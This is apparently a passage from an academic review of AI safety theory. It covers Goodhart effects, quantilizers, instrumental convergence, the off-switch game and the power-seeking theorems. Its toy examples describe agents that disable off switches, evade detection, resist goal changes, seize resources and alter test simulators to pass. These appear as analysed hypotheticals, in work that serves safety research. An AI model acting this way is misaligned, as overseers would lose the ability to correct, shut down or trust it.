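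In their example of the danger, a coding agent runs the software for a power grid and is scored on the number of outages and whether its code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent can reduce the count by loosening the thresholds, and it can keep passing the tests by altering the simulator. Both changes raise its score and make a catastrophic blackout more likely. An agent acting at random would struggle even to get a code change accepted.

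Designers could forbid these two tricks once they had thought of them, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many others to list. They prove a lower limit on how much information about people's wishes a safe objective must contain. In a simple version, each outcome is either safe or unsafe. The agent can bring about only some outcomes, and the designers do not know in advance which ones. Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe and the designers want at least a 50% chance of a safe result. The number of bits the objective needs is then about 4 divided by the probability that the agent can bring about any particular outcome. If that probability is one in a billion, the objective needs about 4 billion bits.

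That is only half a gigabyte, which is small by the standards of modern AI, so the argument depends on the real numbers being far larger. Marklund and colleagues think they are, because describing a single outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and the designers might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

The result also depends on how well judgements carry over from one case to another. The main theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, which is false of human values. Somebody who learns that one blackout is bad can infer that most blackouts are. A second theorem allows outcomes to fall into known groups of equal value, but still treats the groups as independent. The result shows that catastrophe is possible without malice or incompetence, but not that a reward model trained on many human judgements would lead to one.

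Marklund and colleagues also prove that even a little information about people's wishes can support an objective that gives better results than no optimisation, provided the optimisation pressure is low enough. They call this Goldilocks' Law, and it agrees with the early, rising part of Gao's curves. The proof shows only that a suitable objective and level of pressure exist, so a designer can't use it to work out where to stop optimising.

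### When more optimisation does no harm

More optimisation is harmless if the proxy ranks all the options in the same order as the true objective. This is true of finished chess games. AlphaZero's estimates of unfinished positions are only proxies, but it learned from its own games, so training corrected those estimates on the kind of positions its search led to.

An imperfect proxy can also be safe to maximise if its errors are independent of the true values and have light tails. People then get less than the score indicates but still gain from every increase in it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes three cases: optimisation stays useful if the true values have heavier tails than the errors, but as the errors' tails get heavier, it becomes useless and then, in some cases, harmful.

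Choosing the highest-scoring plan works well if the earlier example is reversed, so that the true values have the heavy tail and the errors follow the bell curve. The best of a million plans is then worth about 1,000, so an error of 5 hardly matters. A rough measure that would be dangerous elsewhere may therefore be good enough in a search for rare, enormous successes, as long as the errors are independent.

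Leaving something out of the proxy does no harm if the system cannot affect it, as with a program that can only make chess moves, or if affecting it would not raise the system's score. Whether survival and resources become useful to a less confined system is a separate question.

### Whether taking the maximum does the damage

A system that settles for less than the highest score might avoid extreme plans. Such a system, called a satisficer, accepts any option whose expected score reaches a threshold. Suppose the town's system picks at random among the divisions with x of at least 5. The true value is then 4.22 on average, compared with 3.16 for the maximiser. With a threshold of x = 9, however, the average is 3.75, which is less than the 4 the town started with, so a demanding satisficer can do harm even if it never picks the maximum.

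The same is true of heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues proved that when a system picks at random among all plans that score above a threshold, the gain still vanishes as the threshold rises.

The threshold also doesn't determine which acceptable plan the satisficer chooses. *New paper* (2015), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies AI risk, mentions the objection that a satisficer might build a maximiser, since that can be a very effective way to reach a threshold. Having the system maximise its chance of reaching the threshold doesn't help either, because it would then take extreme measures to raise that chance from 99.9% to 99.99%.

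In a 2016 workshop paper, Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed the quantilizer as an alternative to a maximiser. It starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely the human is to take them. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1%, it does something a person might well do in the best one of a hundred attempts.

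The guarantee holds because restricting the choice to the top fraction q makes each action in that fraction 1/q times as likely as before and rules out all others. If each action's hidden harm is zero or more, the expected harm can rise to at most 1/q times its previous level, however wrong the proxy is. Suppose a trusted person would cause a certain disaster once in a million times. With q = 1%, the quantilizer would cause it at most once in 10,000 times, even if the proxy ranked it highest. With that ranking, a maximiser choosing from the same actions would cause it every time.

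This is a stricter limit than a penalty on KL divergence. In the heavy-tailed example, training made an answer with an enormous error ten million times more likely while barely increasing the divergence. A quantilizer with q = 1% could have made that answer at most a hundred times more likely.

Picking the best of n draws from a trusted source (best-of-n) gives almost the same protection. If a disaster turns up once in a million draws, the chance that it is among 100 draws is at most one in 10,000, so the chance of picking it is no higher. Best-of-n still takes a maximum, so the danger depends more on how strongly the system selects, and on how far its options go beyond what people trust, than on taking a maximum as such.

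The drawback is weaker performance. The table reuses the bell-curve example, in which the proxy's errors have the same spread as the true values and a random plan from the trusted distribution is worth 0 on average.

| Fraction q | Average true value | Limit on a one-in-a-million disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10% | 1.2 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 1.9 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 2.4 | 1 in 1,000 |

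The best of a million plans would be worth 3.4, so a quantilizer with q = 1% gives up nearly half of the possible gain. Each further tenfold cut in q loosens the limit on disasters tenfold but adds less true value than the one before. When disasters would do a lot of harm, a moderate q will often be better.

MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers do badly when they make many choices. If each of 1,000 separate decisions carries the full one-in-10,000 risk, the chance of at least one disaster is nearly 10%. The problem is worse when a disaster takes several steps. Suppose a disaster requires three actions in a row, and a trusted person would take each one 1% of the time. The person would cause the disaster one time in a million, but a quantilizer that picks each action separately from the top 1% could cause it every time. Picking a whole plan at once avoids this, but then the trusted distribution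 has to cover whole plans.

The quantilizer's behaviour also depends on that distribution. If handing the job to a maximiser is very unlikely under it, the quantilizer will seldom do so, which answers the objection to satisficers. If handing work to powerful AI systems is common, the protection is weak. And for a task that people would manage only once in a billion attempts, such as finding a cure that no laboratory has found, q has to be about one in a billion for the quantilizer to have a good chance of success. At that setting, the guarantee no longer rules out a disaster that a person would cause once in a billion attempts.

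## How one fixed goal can make survival and resources useful

An instrumental goal is a goal a system pursues because it helps to reach another one, as staying switched on would help a chess robot to win more games. Suppose an agent has to catalogue a library's books by the end of the month, and scores 1 if it finishes in time and 0 if it doesn't. In 100 attempts, it finishes 90 times, the staff switch it off 8 times because they need the computer, and it fails twice for other reasons.

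Suppose the agent can disable its off switch without losing or risking anything. The 8 interrupted attempts then succeed too, so its chance of finishing rises from 0.90 to 0.98. A maximiser therefore disables the switch, and would do so even for a gain of 0.001.

Now suppose the staff catch half of all such attempts and end the task whenever they do. If the agent tries to disable the switch, its chance of success is only 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.49, compared with 0.90 if it leaves the switch alone, so it leaves it alone. If the staff catch an attempt with probability c, trying to disable the switch gives the better chance of success when (1 − c) × 0.98 is more than 0.90, which means c is below about 8%. An agent that leaves its switch alone today may therefore disable it once it gets better at hiding the attempt, even if its goal hasn't changed.

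Disabling the switch would not be worthwhile if doing so took time away from the books and lowered the chance of finishing by more than 0.08, or if the objective included a penalty of more than 0.08 for disabling the switch.

Finally, it depends on how long the task lasts. Suppose there is a 1% chance each day that the staff switch the agent off, and nothing else can go wrong.

| Length of task | Chance of finishing with the switch left alone | Highest risk of getting caught that is worth taking |
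|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 99% | 1% |
| 10 days | 90% | 10% |
| 100 days | 37% | 63% |

### Bostrom's list

The same reasoning applies to more than survival. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) listed five instrumental goals that would help an agent achieve almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. His instrumental convergence thesis is that many different final goals share such instrumental goals.

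The first item on the list is self-preservation, which is useful to an agent if its final goal extends some way into the future. The second is keeping the final goal unchanged. If somebody reprogrammes the library agent to sort newspapers, it probably won't finish the catalogue. Bostrom considers keeping the goal more basic than survival for software, because a copy with the same goal can finish the original's work.

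The other three are better reasoning, better technology and more resources. The library agent would make fewer mistakes if it reasoned better, and would work faster with a better scanner or a second computer. But each of these takes effort or resources to get, and may not be worth it. An agent with reliable experts to consult may have little need for more intelligence of its own. Bostrom's example from nature is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

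Bostrom argues that even an agent with a modest goal can have a use for large amounts of resources. A superintelligent machine whose goal concerned only one small region of space could use resources from elsewhere to work out how best to manage that region, and to defend it. He assumes that the machine has no serious rivals and can expand using few resources, by sending out spacecraft that copy themselves. Without that technology, or if competitors have already taken the resources, expanding may use up more than it gains.

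Bostrom avoids Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People file tax returns to avoid trouble that would get in the way of their other goals, but we don't usually say they have a drive to do it. Likewise, when the staff become more watchful, the library agent has no urge to survive that it must suppress. Omohundro allows exceptions for what he calls perverse goals, such as turning yourself off.

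### Whether a maximiser would protect its goal

*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* presents the usual argument for goal preservation. A system that only maximises a utility function will never choose an action that it can predict will alter that function. Suppose the staff offer to reassign the library agent to newspapers, which would cut the chance of a finished catalogue from 0.90 to 0.10. The agent scores the offer by its current objective, so it refuses. People who want to correct a badly chosen goal may therefore meet the same resistance as people who want to reach the off switch.

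Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality does not require an agent to protect its goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines instrumental rationality as adopting suitable means to one's ends. An agent that has given up a goal no longer has that end, so it cannot be failing to pursue it. There is therefore no moment at which giving up the goal makes the agent instrumentally irrational. This can be true even though keeping a goal usually makes success more likely.

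The argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks every rational agent must guard its goals. But it doesn't change what the library agent does, because a maximiser follows its choice rule whether or not rationality requires that rule. Accepting the newspapers is one of its options. The agent still has the old goal when it compares 0.10 with 0.90, and it chooses based on that comparison.

This assumes that the agent scores the future by its present goal. It could instead score each future day by whatever goal it will have on that day. Exchanging a hard goal for an easy one would then raise its score, so it might accept the newspapers. In the online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, one reader thought it plausible that AI systems will score the future by their present values, because people roughly do so and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems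 that don't. This is a prediction about what developers will build, which logic alone can't settle.

A maximiser may also change its goal when doing so serves its current goal. Bostrom suggests that an agent might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they would be willing to make deals with it.

### A goal of ten paperclips

Even an agent with a limited goal may never have a reason to stop. Suppose it has to make ten paperclips and scores 1 if ten good ones exist and 0 otherwise. After making them, it is 99% sure that it counted correctly and that all ten meet the specifications. A second check raises this to 99.9%, and a third to 99.99%. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so the agent keeps checking if checking carries no penalty and no other action scores higher.

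Bostrom gives the example of an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. The goal limits the number of paperclips, but not what the agent does to be sure it has made them. The agent could keep acquiring resources to run more tests, guard the paperclips, or stop people from switching off the machine that does the checking.

A limited goal makes gambles less attractive. For an agent that gets one point for every paperclip, without limit, a plan with a 1% chance of a million paperclips and a 99% chance of none is worth 10,000 points, so it prefers that plan to ten certain paperclips. For the agent that needs only ten, the same plan is worth 0.01, while stopping is worth 0.99. Since it can gain at most another 0.01, it should reject any measure with more than a 1% risk of ruining everything. This gives some protection against desperate plans, but none against measures that carry little risk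 for the agent and do a lot of harm to other people, and a very capable agent might find many of those.

The incentive disappears when extra certainty would subtract more from the score than it adds. If each check subtracts 0.0005 points, the agent will do a second check, which adds 0.009, and a third, which adds 0.0009, but not a fourth, which would add only 0.00009. For this to work, the objective has to subtract points for everything the agent might use, including things that belong to other people. The incentive also disappears once nothing the agent does can affect the score. If the objective counts the paperclips only once, at noon, the agent has a reason to survive until then but not afterwards.

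### The 2019 debate about a coffee robot

In September 2019, the neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued in *Scientific American* that people fear an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. In the online discussion that followed, the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied with a toy problem. A robot gets its only reward from fetching coffee. There is a small chance that a human will switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The best plan for fetching the coffee includes pressing the button, even though nobody built hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct into the robot.

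Zador objected that Russell had stipulated that this plan was best. He argued that killing people is risky because others would retaliate or build robots to protect themselves, and that a robot powerful enough to ignore that risk would have many other options, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that people should also avoid building a robot that nobody can switch off.

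Russell's assumptions amount to setting the library agent's risk of getting caught at zero, while Zador expected that risk to be high. Both reasoned correctly from their assumptions. They disagreed about how capable such a machine would be compared with the people around it, which a toy problem can't answer. Zador's force field example also shows that a machine can avoid shutdown without hurting anyone.

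LeCun accepted that the reasoning worked in principle but thought it irrelevant in practice. He said the robot no longer needs to survive once it has delivered the coffee. He argued that designers would have to be extraordinarily stupid to give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and incompetent if they couldn't add new terms to it when problems came up. As a last resort, people could attack the machine physically or build a specialised one to defeat it. He also claimed that instrumental goals influence behaviour much less than built-in ones, because otherwise orangutans would try to dominate each other.

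Orangutans are some evidence that a fairly intelligent creature need not seek power. They are little evidence about maximisers, because a maximiser weighs an instrumental goal solely by how much it adds to the expected score.

LeCun's proposal for safeguards is more promising. A penalty of more than 0.08 for disabling the off switch would stop the library agent from disabling it. But the agent could still lock the staff out of the room or copy itself to another computer, unless the designers had thought to penalise those actions too. Russell doubted that anyone could write the right objective in advance. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and Russell took this as proof that a company could put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun saw it as an ordinary case of noticing a problem and fixing it, as governments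 do with laws.

The two men agreed on more than their tone suggested. An objective that people can correct is no longer fixed, and Russell also wanted developers to stop building machines with fixed objectives. But a maximiser that can predict a correction may resist it. Facebook's software could not predict or resist a correction, so the company's success in changing its objective is weak evidence about machines that could.

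LeCun added that AI systems of the time were not autonomous. They optimised an objective during training and then carried out their task without reference to it. AI agents can now plan and act on computers, but this does not settle whether trained systems maximise anything.

Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, tried to summarise the dispute by suggesting that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of getting the objectives right, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk when humanity's survival was at stake. Bengio shared some of LeCun's hope that machines could learn good objectives, but he expected mistakes to do more harm as AI systems grew more powerful. He also worried that somebody would release a dangerous system out of greed or stupidity even if safeguards existed.

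### From useful power to catastrophe

Power is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and control over people is one form of it. Although power is useful, a machine would not necessarily take over the world to get it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that people often treat as one.

He calls the weakest of them Goal Realization, the claim that things like power would improve an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. This claim depends only on which means help with which ends. But *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's version needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and criticises two existing accounts. The meaning is clear for the library agent, because a useful means is one that raises its expected score.

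Goal Pursuit is the claim that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue survival and resources. It follows from the usefulness of these things only if the agents behave roughly like maximisers and nothing else they value outweighs the gain. Thorstad has many uses for money but would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

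The argument for an AI catastrophe needs a claim about how much power agents would pursue. Thorstad calls this claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and it is that many agents would pursue so much power that success would permanently disempower humanity. Suppose the library agent can raise its chance of finishing to 0.97 by borrowing a second computer, and to 0.98 by taking control of every computer in the world. The takeover adds only 0.01 over borrowing. The agent will settle for the borrowed computer if its objective subtracts more than 0.01 for a takeover, but it will take over if the objective gives the takeover no weight and it can do so safely.

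An objective can therefore fail by giving far too little weight to human disempowerment. It can also fail by valuing something else so much that the penalty no longer matters, which Thorstad calls rapid swamping. If a takeover loses a million points and each paperclip adds one, a takeover that yields two million paperclips still raises the total score. The goal of ten paperclips is worth at most one point in total, so it can't outweigh the penalty.

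Thorstad doubts that developers will build systems with failures this large. He acknowledges that training can produce odd results, such as a simulated agent that put a bucket over its head to avoid seeing dry tomatoes, but many such examples involve very simple systems. Language models understand instructions much better. When he asked GPT-4o to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it refused to consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up the research.

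This is a fair objection to stories in which a highly intelligent machine takes its instructions too literally. But it is weak evidence about behaviour, because a model's answer to a hypothetical question may differ from what it does when working on a task. A model could also understand what people want without giving it any weight. Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. But his claim is about which machines are possible, whereas Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is about which ones are likely, and that depends on how developers train them.

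### Shorter horizons

Shortening the agent's horizon, which is how far into the future outcomes count towards its score, can weaken the incentive. Suppose the library agent now catalogues one shelf a day and gets a point for each. It could spend five days getting a second computer that would double its speed. Over T days it would complete T shelves without the second computer and 2(T − 5) with it, so the computer is worth getting only if the horizon is longer than ten days. An agent that counts only this week's shelves has no reason to get the computer or to prevent a shutdown next week.

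A short horizon doesn't remove incentives that arise within it. Russell's robot still presses the button, even though fetching coffee takes only minutes. The agent may also find a way around the cut-off. If its score stops counting when the computer's clock reaches Friday, it can gain by setting the clock back. An agent that ignores everything after this week is also poorly suited to a year-long project, because it will neglect harmless preparations as well as dangerous ones.

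Discounting is a gentler version, in which each day counts for a fixed fraction γ of the day before. If the library never runs out of shelves, the agent's total score is 1/(1 − γ) without the second computer and 2γ⁵/(1 − γ) with it. At γ = 0.9 the totals are 10 and 11.8, so the computer is worth getting. At γ = 0.8 they are 5 and 3.3, so it is not. The choice depends on the delay between what the agent gives up and what it gains. For this reason, Bostrom argues that discounting alone would not eventually stop a machine from expanding through space. Both what the machine gives up to launch a spacecraft in the distant future and what it gains from the launch count for very little today.

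### A robot that is unsure what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposes making the machine uncertain about its objective. The robot tries to maximise what a human values, without knowing exactly what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide.

Suppose the action is worth +1 to the human with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot proposes the action and the human knows its value, she allows it when it is good and vetoes it when it is bad. Proposing it is therefore worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 on average, which is more than either alternative, so the robot leaves its off switch working.

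The robot gains from the veto only because the veto depends on whether the action is good. If lightning stopped the robot 40% of the time, regardless of the action's value, waiting would be worth 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, less than the 0.2 from acting at once. The robot would then protect itself against lightning while leaving the human in control. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This is because the human's decision gives the robot free information, which can't lower the expected value of a choice.

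*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) states the main assumption, which is that the robot doesn't know what the action is worth but the human does. Real people make mistakes. If the action has a 60% chance of being worth 1 and a 40% chance of being worth −1, acting without waiting for the human is worth 0.2 on average. If the human decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 0.6(1 − e) − 0.4e = 0.6 − e, which beats 0.2 only if e is below 0.4. More generally, if the robot thinks the action is good with probability p, and p is above one half, it defers only when e is below 1 − p, meaning that the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. A robot that is 99% sure the action is good therefore won't defer to a human who makes mistakes 2% of the time.

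Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also studied a human who errs mainly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C).

Here π′ measures how sharply the human's probability of allowing the action rises with the action's value, E[π′] is the average of π′, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot therefore has a stronger incentive to wait when it is uncertain and the human's choices closely follow the action's value, and a weaker one when it strongly expects the action to be good or bad. A robot can sometimes be right to overrule a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch.

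As the robot learns what people want, it becomes less uncertain and has less incentive to defer. Designers can't solve this by keeping it extremely uncertain, because it would then be of little use, especially if it had many actions to choose from. The game also covers just one decision, in which the human is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself.

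A more serious problem is that the robot may have the wrong model of what people value. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines this problem. An incorrigible system is one that resists correction, and CIRL is the broader theory of robots that learn their objective from people. Suppose a programming error makes the robot certain that a harmful action is good. It will then treat any veto of that action as a mistake, and if it expects the human to make any mistakes at all, it will rate bypassing her above letting her decide. The paper argues that errors in the model are quite realistic, because no machine can reason over all possible worlds and all possible values.

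*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) found that a robot is less obedient than it should be if its model of human preferences lacks something people care about, and more obedient if the model includes irrelevant features. Designers should therefore prefer a model with too many features to one with too few. The robot can also check its own model for missing features. With a correct model, it should almost always obey the first order it receives, so if it calculates that it should disobey that order, its model probably lacks something and it should do as people say.

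## What the power-seeking theorems prove

The calculations for the library agent started from a known goal. People who worry about future AI systems usually don't know what goals those systems will have, so several researchers have tried to prove what an agent with a randomly chosen goal would probably do.

Most of their proofs rely on counting the outcomes that each option leaves open. Suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to one final state, or stay on and then choose among three others. If the rewards of the four states are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Three of the four require staying on, so an agent that maximises the reward of its final state stays on with probability 75%. If staying on gave it a choice of 99 final states, the probability would be 99%.

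The count doesn't assume any wish to survive. One time in four, shutdown has the highest reward and the agent switches itself off.

It does assume that the agent gets to choose again later. Suppose instead that an agent that stays on ends up in one of the three states at random, with equal probability. It then compares the reward for shutdown with the average reward of the other three. If the distribution of rewards is symmetric, like a bell curve, each is equally likely to be higher, so the agent is as likely to shut down as to stay on. A random goal is therefore more likely to favour staying on because the agent can choose again later, not simply because more things can happen.

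### Power as an average over goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) built a general theory on this kind of count in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They wanted to know whether the fear of power-seeking machines comes only from projecting human traits onto them, as LeCun and Zador had suggested.

Their setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions and, for each action in each state, the probabilities of the next state. These probabilities don't depend on how the agent reached the present state. A reward function gives every state a number, and the agent collects the reward of each state it visits. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is the discount from the previous section. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. An optimal policy has the highest expected total of discounted rewards, and V*(s) is that total when the agent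 starts in state s.

A state that is excellent for one goal may be useless for another. Turner and colleagues therefore measure a state's power by averaging over a distribution of reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)].

The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent's choices can't affect it. The rewards that follow have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into a weighted average. POWER is the average reward per step that an agent can expect from now on if it acts optimally for whatever goal it turns out to have.

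Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down gets the same reward forever, which is 1/2 on average. An agent that can settle in either of two states chooses the better one, which is worth 2/3 on average. The table gives the values for γ close to 1.

| The agent's position | POWER |
|---|---|
| Shut down | 0.50 |
| In a state where it can stay, or alternate with a second state where it cannot stay | 0.58 |
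| Able to settle in either of two states | 0.67 |
| Able to settle in any of three states | 0.75 |

In this theory, an action counts as power-seeking if it leads to states with higher POWER than the alternative does. For example, an agent may be seeking power in this sense if it walks into a room with two doors rather than a room with one.

The probability of avoiding shutdown also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. In the counting example, suppose the agent must pass through a waiting state, which has its own reward, before reaching one of the three final states. An agent with γ = 0 counts only the next step, so it compares the waiting state with shutdown and is equally likely to prefer either. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probability of staying on is 1/2 + γ/4, which is 50% at γ = 0, 62.5% at γ = 0.5 and 72.5% at γ = 0.9.

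### What "most reward functions" means

POWER depends on the distribution of goals used to calculate the average. If the distribution contains only one goal, which rewards nothing except being shut down, the shutdown state has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues wanted a result that didn't depend on choosing a distribution, so they compared each reward function with its rearrangements, which assign the same rewards to different states.

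Suppose the four rewards in the counting example are 10, 5, 2 and 0. There are 24 ways to assign them to the four final states. Six of these give the 10 to shutdown, and the other 18 give it to a state on the "stay on" side. The split is the same for any four different numbers. "Most reward functions" means most of the arrangements in each such family, not most of the goals a developer would give a machine.

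In larger environments an agent can move around and revisit states, so counting final states is not enough. Turner and colleagues consider how an agent could divide its time among the states. State A contains a copy of state B's options if, after some states have swapped labels, everything the agent could do from B it could also do from A. For example, if the agent can either stay in A or move to one other state, swapping the labels of A and shutdown turns "remain shut down for ever" into "stay in A for ever". A therefore contains a copy of everything shutdown offers, along with an option that shutdown lacks.

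Thorstad restates two theorems by Turner and colleagues. In the first, a position that contains a copy of another's options has at least as much POWER as the other for most reward functions, whatever the discount. The second concerns two actions, each leading to a separate region that the agent can't reach any other way. If the first region contains a copy of the second's options, the first action is optimal at least as often as the second for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues also proved that agents that maximise their long-run average reward tend to head for larger sets of final states. Shutdown is usually a single state, so these agents tend to avoid it.

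Here "most" means only that at least as many arrangements favour the larger side as favour the smaller one, which allows for a tie. Turner and colleagues also conjectured, but did not prove, that when γ is close to 1, optimal agents tend to gather resources at the expense of any other agents.

### Agents that do not maximise

The same kind of count works for systems that are not maximisers. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach an apple or a cherry. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three endings. Death is the best ending in two of them, and one of the fruits is the best in the other four.

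Turner and Tadepalli call a way of making decisions retargetable if changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. For a maximiser, the settings are the utilities. Suppose each setting that leads to death can be matched with n settings that lead to survival, and no survival setting is matched twice. Then at least n times as many settings lead to survival as to death. This improves on the earlier theorems, which gave no ratio. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, a player has five possible first moves. If a program picks whichever first move has the highest reward, at least four times as many arrangements of the rewards lead it to pick one of the other moves as lead it to pick "down".

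A program can be retargetable without having a goal. One of the paper's examples is a program with a six-setting dial, on which only the first setting leads to death. Another program ignores its settings and picks at random from three endings, one of which is death, so it survives two times in three. It has no goal that survival would serve, but it still "tends to seek power" as the theorem defines the phrase. A program that always chooses death is not retargetable.

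The theorem therefore covers many more systems than the earlier theorems, but it explains less about why any of them would act as it does. It is based on counting settings, whereas a developer will choose one deliberately.

### Taking resources from people who need them

These theorems concern options, not resources such as energy or money. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) describes an older model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2016) that deals with resources directly. Benson-Tilsen and Soares divide the universe into regions, and the agent's total score is the sum of its scores for each region. The agent can move resources between regions. Its goal isn't random, so the model doesn't involve counting goals.

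Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved three results about an agent that can take resources out of a region and get back at least as much as it puts in. If the agent's score doesn't depend on what happens in that region, taking the resources never lowers its score. If it can also use them to raise its score elsewhere, every optimal plan takes resources from the region. If its score does depend on the region, the agent still takes them whenever the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose there.

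The paper's example is a universe made of bits. The agent gains one unit of energy by scrambling a bit that is set to 1, and can spend a unit to change a 0 into a 1. Suppose people live in a region with ten 1s, and another region has ten 0s. Each 1 is worth 0.9 to the agent in the people's region and 1 in the other region. Leaving everything alone scores 9. Scrambling all the people's bits and using the energy to change the other region's 0s into 1s scores 10, so the agent does that, even though it values the 1s in the people's region almost as much.

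Thorstad replies that the designers choose the weights. If they gave the people's region a weight of 1.1, the agent would have reason to bring energy in from elsewhere. He also suggests ways to make large sacrifices less attractive, such as limiting how much the agent can gain from any one region, or stopping it from considering actions that people would probably judge catastrophic. But Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that even an agent that gives the people's region a high weight rearranges it to suit its own score, which people may not want.

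The model supports Omohundro's claim that an indifferent agent will take what it can use, if taking it is easy. But people already knew that being useful to somebody who doesn't care about you is dangerous. Thorstad compares this to grinding his coffee beans every morning. The model provides no way to estimate how likely developers are to build an agent with the wrong weights.

### Power in a decision tree

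Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks what remains true with fewer assumptions about the agent's goals and surroundings. Tarsney uses finite decision trees, in which an agent that maximises expected utility can assign any utilities to the final outcomes. This allows for goals other than rewards that add up over time, as in a Markov decision process.

A random goal has to meet three conditions. First, no outcome is favoured in advance, so swapping the utilities of two outcomes gives a goal that is just as likely. Second, no set of utilities is ruled out. Third, the agent is practically certain to prefer some outcomes to others, since a system that didn't would hardly count as an agent. The utilities don't have to be independent of one another, as they were in the opening example.

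Power here is the range of lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery gives each outcome a probability. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose the first position. If the first position's range extends beyond the other's in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it.

For an example of the second case, suppose there are three outcomes, and a poor agent gets each of them with probability 1/3. With more money, it could raise the probability of any one outcome to 0.4, leaving 0.3 for each of the others. An agent that values the outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0 expects 0.5 if it stays poor and 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55 if it gets the money. Any other agent that isn't indifferent between all three outcomes would gain too. To get the money, the first agent would accept any risk below about 9% of ending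 up with its worst outcome.

Tarsney applies this to survival. An agent that stays alive can usually choose to do nothing, which gives it the same lottery as dying. Survival therefore adds options without removing any. The same is true of free information, because an agent can ignore what it learns. In practice, though, money and information are rarely free.

Having more options of a different kind is a less reliable guide to which path an agent will take. Suppose one path gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Another path lets the agent choose between two lotteries, one with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, and the other with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The second path contains a copy of the first, with outcomes 1 and 2 exchanged, and an extra lottery. Outcome 3 has the same probability throughout, so the agent's choice depends only on whether it prefers outcome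 1 or outcome 2. If it prefers outcome 1 it takes the first path, and if it prefers outcome 2 it takes the second. An agent with random preferences is equally likely to take either path, so the extra lottery does not make the second path more likely.

### Options that power cannot rank

Tarsney also proved that no measure of power can rank every pair of options in a way that predicts what random agents will choose. For four outcomes, the proof compares two options. Option A lets the agent rule out one outcome and get each of the other three with probability 1/3. Option B lets it raise one outcome to probability 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the others.

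| What the agent values | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome at 1 and three at 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

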